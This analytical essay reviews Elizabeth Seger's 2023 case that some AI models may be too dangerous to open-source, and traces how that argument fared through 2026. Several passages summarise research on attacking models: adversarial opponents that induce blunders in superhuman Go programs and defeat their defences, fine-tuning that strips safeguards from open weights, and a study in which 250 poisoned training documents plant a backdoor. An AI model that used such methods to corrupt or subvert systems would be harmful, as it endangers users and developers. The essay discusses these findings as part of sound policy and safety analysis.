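In their recommendations, Seger and colleagues do not specify which models are too risky. In a footnote, they decline to predict how dangerous the next generation of models will be, yet elsewhere they call it "prudent to assume" that it could pose specific extreme risks. The two statements are compatible, since people insure their houses without predicting a fire. But the assumption has much the same effect as a prediction, because it means developers should prepare immediately. Without a threshold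 for unacceptable risk, developers could also have to make the same assumption about every new generation.

This vagueness may help explain why the central claim attracts wide agreement. Seger said on AXRP that she had attended workshops with strong supporters of open source and people who wanted to shut AI down, and that every group agreed there might one day be a model too dangerous to open-source. That gave them a place to start, but they could agree on it without agreeing on whether any particular model was too dangerous.

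### Filan's objections

Filan asked whether a model too dangerous to open-source would also be too dangerous to build. Seger accepted there was an argument for this, but she thought a coordinated pause was unlikely and wanted a plan for what to do without one. More capable models might also bring great benefits, and it is easier to keep people safe if the most dangerous models do not spread widely.

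To put her last point in numbers, if 10,000 groups each had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with a model, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63 per cent, compared with 0.01 per cent for a single developer with the same odds. Some models could therefore be acceptable for one company to hold but too risky to release to everyone. Keeping the weights private would help much less if the danger were that the developer itself could not control the model.

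Filan then raised the example of KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents that beat it in more than 97 per cent of games. These opponents played Go poorly but won by getting KataGo to make serious blunders. KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness, and the researchers tested the fixes. Seger agreed that this kind of cooperation is a major benefit of open development, but expected it to be harder with larger and more complex models.

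Later results support her view that flaws in AI are easier to find than to fix. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences for Go programs, and newly trained opponents defeated all of them. One defence put the program through nine rounds of attack and retraining. A new opponent trained with less than 5 per cent as much computing power still won 81 per cent of games against it, although the opponent did worse when the program searched further ahead.

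But the attackers didn't need KataGo's weights. They only had to see how it responded to different positions, which an API might also have allowed. Filan concluded that an API protects a model less than people might think, and Seger replied that outsiders can therefore do a lot of safety research without the weights. Since attackers may be able to find flaws through an API, the difficulty of fixing those flaws is a problem for closed models too, so it is only a limited argument against open release.

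Filan also asked whether open AI could help people defend themselves against the harm it causes, for example by designing a treatment for an AI-designed pathogen. Seger worried about an arms race and preferred to prevent misuse in the first place, but said of her reply, "I'm not doing a very good job answering this question." When Filan suggested using AI to watch for threats, she liked his example of testing wastewater for new pathogens. She added that an API already lets its owner see how people use a model. The report answers Filan's question better by arguing that defensive uses of AI were still underdeveloped and would be hard to deploy across a whole society. Some viruses also resist vaccines, so a defender with an equally good model might still fail to protect people.

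Seger said the substitutes could recover more of some benefits of open-sourcing than others. She thought outside evaluation probably gained the most from open release. For safety research, she guessed that other methods could recover "the vast majority" of the benefit, since research on the largest models needs well-resourced institutions anyway. She gave no figures, and the estimate seems optimistic because it relies on research APIs and access bodies that someone would still have to build and pay for. Seger acknowledged that open-sourcing is easier than the alternatives, which take more money, organisation and cooperation.

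Filan asked why the report looked for alternatives to open release instead of ways to make it safer. Seger said that making open release safer was the harder technical problem and "definitely beyond my area of expertise". She mentioned watermarks that users could not remove, and chips that would stop working if someone tampered with a model. Filan pointed out that watermarking can fail if even one good model is available without a watermark. Seger's more practical suggestion was to "open source slowly", through staged release.

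Casper and colleagues have since taken up the technical question and list 16 unsolved problems. One promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. In some experiments this greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, but one attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. Casper and colleagues warn that users can undo any safeguard with enough fine-tuning, so developers can only hope to make harmful changes sufficiently laborious.

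## How has the 2023 argument fared, and has Seger's position changed?

By mid-2024, people on both sides of the debate accepted the 2023 report's central claim, that some future models may be too dangerous to open-source. The report's evidence on biological weapons has fared worse, and strong Chinese open-weight models have made its advice harder to follow. Seger has not withdrawn the central claim, but she now gives more attention to the benefits of openness.

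### The evidence on biological weapons

The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023), in *Propaganda or Science*, checked the report's citations on biological weapons and concluded that none was good evidence for restricting open models. By 1a3orn's two tests, a language model adds to the danger only if it provides information people could not easily find elsewhere and a lack of information is what stops them from building a weapon. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb, for example, is probably getting refined uranium, so censoring physics textbooks would achieve little.

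Few of the citations addressed either test. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 could re-engineer some biochemical compounds, but details of those compounds were already online. Anthropic issued its warning after more than 150 hours of testing with experts, but published its conclusions without the data. In the experiment that policy papers cited most often, students without scientific training asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots gave some alarming answers, but no comparison group tried the same task with a search engine, so the experiment could not show that chatbots made the task easier.

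1a3orn described the report as an argument for banning powerful open models. In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, a reader quoted the footnote in which Seger and her co-authors say they do not claim that existing models are too risky. 1a3orn partly conceded the point, but replied that the report's factual claims were about models that may be far in the future, while its recommendations were about what to do now. One of the report's co-authors accepted the criticism of the biology literature and of how strongly the case had been put.

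Another commenter, who worked at a biosecurity organisation, said that researchers often have evidence that would be dangerous to publish. That is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it. 1a3orn answered that an organisation seeking new laws on the basis of secret information should be unusually open about the rest of its reasoning and pay trusted critics to test it.

The criticism is right about the citations, but it does not refute the central claim. A model that would help thousands of people make biological weapons should not be free to download, and no experiment is needed to show that. But the report also advised developers to prepare immediately, which makes sense only if such models might arrive soon. For biology, the main reason to think so in 2023 was Anthropic's unpublished data.

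Hong and colleagues (2026) later ran a trial with a proper comparison, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without help from AI models in a real laboratory. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. The result counts against the early end of Anthropic's two-to-three-year forecast, at least for novices. It is weaker evidence about trained biologists, and models have improved a great deal since mid-2025.

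The possible harm is large enough that even a small effect would matter. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that openly releasing models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 extra deaths a year on average, mostly from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people. Raising the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.1 percentage points would cause 30,000 expected deaths, so reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.33 points, or deadlier pandemics. The estimate also depends heavily on the number of reasonably competent bioterrorists, which is very uncertain. Still, "significantly helps amateurs" is a more definite threshold than any in the 2023 report.

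### Marginal risk

Other critics objected to the general case for restricting open models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and Bommasani, 2024) argues that the relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk that open release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools such as web search already allow. The paper reviews research on misuses including disinformation, cyber-attacks, scams and biological weapons, and finds that most of it did not clearly assess this added risk.

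They propose a six-step analysis, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. For example, someone worried about scam emails would first specify who might send them and how. The next two steps are to find out how much harm such emails already do and how well existing filters work. The last three are to look for evidence that open weights increase the harm, assess how hard it would be to improve the filters, and state the remaining uncertainties.

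This is a fair standard, and the 2023 report did not meet it. Seger and her co-authors sometimes compared a model with the internet, but they did not work through the comparison for each kind of misuse. The best reply comes from *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which warns that evidence to justify restrictions might appear only after someone has developed or released a dangerous model. If its weights were already public, it would be too late to keep them private.

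The choice of baseline also matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten successive open models raises the risk of some attack by 10 per cent over its previous level. Each release would look fairly harmless, but together they would raise the risk by about 160 per cent. A developer that compared its model only with the previous open model would miss most of this increase.

Mozilla's 2023 *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* is less technical. It accepts that people can misuse open models but points out that they can misuse closed ones too, and argues that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. It calls the idea that only tight proprietary control can prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". Seger does not hold that view, but the statement does conflict with her doubt that outsiders can fix AI models as easily as they fix ordinary software.

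### Agreement in 2024

The US government asked for public comments on open weights in February 2024 and received 332. In July the NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, set thresholds for concern and prepare to act if the risks grew. The evidence would include how long open models take to match the best closed ones.

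The same month, *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer et al., 2024) reported seven points of agreement from a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace meeting in Italy. All the participants signed the paper. Seger was one of its 18 authors, who came from AI companies, universities and civil society.

The paper describes open models as a positive and lasting part of AI, but says that a few models, mostly future ones, may call for more restrictive release. For these it recommends "precautionary friction", such as staged release or structured access, in which outsiders use or study a model through a channel its developer controls. This is close to the 2023 report's position, although the paper puts more weight on marginal risk and adds that developers should also assess marginal benefits.

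The signatories knew of no compelling evidence that a major AI company had released an open model that it clearly should not have. They called this judgement tentative, because nobody yet had a good way to measure a model's overall effect. In one respect they went further than Seger had in 2023, since they thought a small number of existing models might already need restriction.

They did not agree on how much risk is too much. Bateman and colleagues treat this partly as a question of values, because people who agree about the evidence may still accept different levels of risk. They ask developers to be consistent and to explain their decisions, but a developer could do both and still release a dangerous model.

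### Hacking and open rivals

The 2023 report's warning about hacking now looks stronger than its warning about biology. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Anthropic has a commercial interest in its models seeming powerful, but the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

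In June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Seger and her co-authors had recommended roughly this kind of staged release. The staged release gave defenders a head start, which they would not have had if Anthropic had published the weights in April. Kapoor and Bommasani had used automated searches for software flaws as an example of low marginal risk, based on experience with earlier technology. They also expected the risk to change as models improved, and it seems to have changed.

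How long a head start lasts depends on how quickly open models catch up. *AI Openness Report* (Lwin, 2026) describes Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, as a frontier-level open-weight model that competes with the best closed ones. However, OpenUK, which published the report, promotes open technology, and "frontier-level" is a loose term. The best open models are probably still some months behind, which would give defenders only those months to prepare before anyone could download a model with similar abilities.

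This weakens the report's recommendations more than its account of the risks. A British or American rule cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, and it could leave domestic developers behind without making anyone much safer. Opposition within the US is also strong. Open Channels FM's *WordPress Backs Open AI Weights and Tackles Agent Sprawl Issues* (2026) reports that more than 270 organisations have urged US policymakers not to restrict open-weight models.

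Later research supports the report's warning that flaws can spread from one model to many products. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security* (De Rivoire, Butts and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The study found that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that an attacker can trigger later, in models of very different sizes. An attacker could put such documents online and wait for developers to train on them. Everyone who adapted an affected open model might then inherit the flaw. The study shows that such an attack is possible but does not measure how often it happens.

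Seger's guess that other methods could recover "the vast majority" of open-sourcing's benefit to safety research remains untested. Testing it would mean comparing what researchers have learned from open weights with what they could have learned through a well-designed research API. OpenMined's *Open Horizons* offers some evidence that controlled access can work for audits, reporting that the non-profit's software has helped outsiders to audit recommendation systems at LinkedIn and Dailymotion securely. But auditing a recommendation system is easier than studying the internal workings of a large language model. Some safety research, such as work on making downloaded models harder to retrain for misuse, also needs open weights.

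### Seger's later statements

In March 2024, Seger discussed open models with the ethicist Wendell Wallach on a Carnegie Council podcast. She said that people wrongly assumed that a model must be either fully open or fully closed, that either all models or none should be opened, and that the choice must be permanent. She again pointed to staged release as an alternative.

She was also wary of corporate control. She said the most convincing argument for it was that governments could more easily regulate a very dangerous model if only three or four companies had it, but she was not sure she accepted even that. Controlling AI too tightly could shut out small developers and whole countries, and let large companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

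Seger argued on the podcast that most of the harm from open release requires little more than the weights, while many of the benefits also require the training code, the data and a record of how the developer built the model. A company that publishes only the weights may therefore create most of the risk and provide only part of the benefit. This argument deserves more attention than it has had. It is a good argument about research but a weaker one about use because, as the NTIA points out, weights alone let a hospital or bank adapt a model and run it on its own computers, without sending confidential data to anyone else.

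Seger supported rules in the EU and the US that required safety tests for models trained with more than a set amount of computation. She called computation a "terrible proxy" for what a model can do, but she liked having a clear cut-off and thought it would restrain the largest companies while leaving smaller ones free to catch up. But as training methods improve, a developer may build an equally dangerous model with less computation and fall below the cut-off.

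She saw a larger gap in the rules, which did not specify whether a developer could still publish a model's weights after finding a dangerous ability in tests. Seger said closing this gap was the next step, and expected a lot of progress within a year.

Demos, where she led digital policy, then worked on openness with Mozilla, which had organised the 2023 statement against tight control. *Open horizons*, which followed a June 2024 workshop, covers what evidence people should collect before releasing a model and how they could reduce the risks of openness. OpenMined mentions two of the technical methods discussed in the paper. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer, could let outsiders examine a closed model without copying it. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up information in a separate database, could let a developer share the model while withholding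 sensitive material.

Demos' next report, *The Open Dividend*, appeared in July 2025 and is much more enthusiastic about openness. According to Mozilla's *Open by Design* (2025), it argues that the UK cannot outspend the US or China on AI but can "out-collaborate" them by making models, data, computing power and safety tools more widely available. This would lower costs, make development more transparent and give the country more control over the technology it depends on. Mozilla, which supported the report, warns about the concentration of power in a few firms but not about the dangers of releasing weights. It credits the argument to Demos as a whole, so the report is better evidence of the think tank's direction than of Seger's own views.

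British policy has moved in a similar direction. ITPro's *The UK is betting big on the power of open source AI* describes a new board, chaired by the AI minister Kanishka Narayan, that gives ten developers under 30 direct access to government. The Tony Blair Institute, Seger's current employer, also favours openness. The institute's *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* proposes a national open-source AI lab, arguing that Britain would get more for its money by building on open foundations than by trying to own the most advanced models. Seger may not share all of the institute's position.

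Ukraine's experience shows why governments find the idea attractive. In another Tony Blair Institute report, a Ukrainian representative explains that the country based its national language model on Google's open-weight Gemma because it wanted control over how the model was adapted. Google cannot take back the weights Ukraine has downloaded. The 2023 report treated this permanence as a danger, but it is one of the main attractions for a country that relies on foreign technology. Ukraine would still depend on Google or another developer for a better model to build on.

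Seger returned to the risks in the May 2026 article by de Rivoire and colleagues. The OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page lists her as one of the article's four authors. The article recommends international work on hidden instructions that hijack AI systems, insecure AI agents, and the poisoning of training data, and argues that no country can solve these problems alone. This recommendation is compatible with the case for national control, since a country can run its own models and still share testing methods with others.

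Seger's emphasis has changed more than her view. In 2023 she already thought that open-sourcing most AI did more good than harm, and the Carnegie paper she signed a year later still makes an exception for the most dangerous models. Her later work has mostly moved on from whether developers should release such models to how countries can benefit from open models and make them safer. That shift is reasonable given that many strong models are already open, but it has not advanced the question of thresholds. The article by de Rivoire and colleagues, published two years after Seger called for rules linking test results to release decisions, does not propose any.
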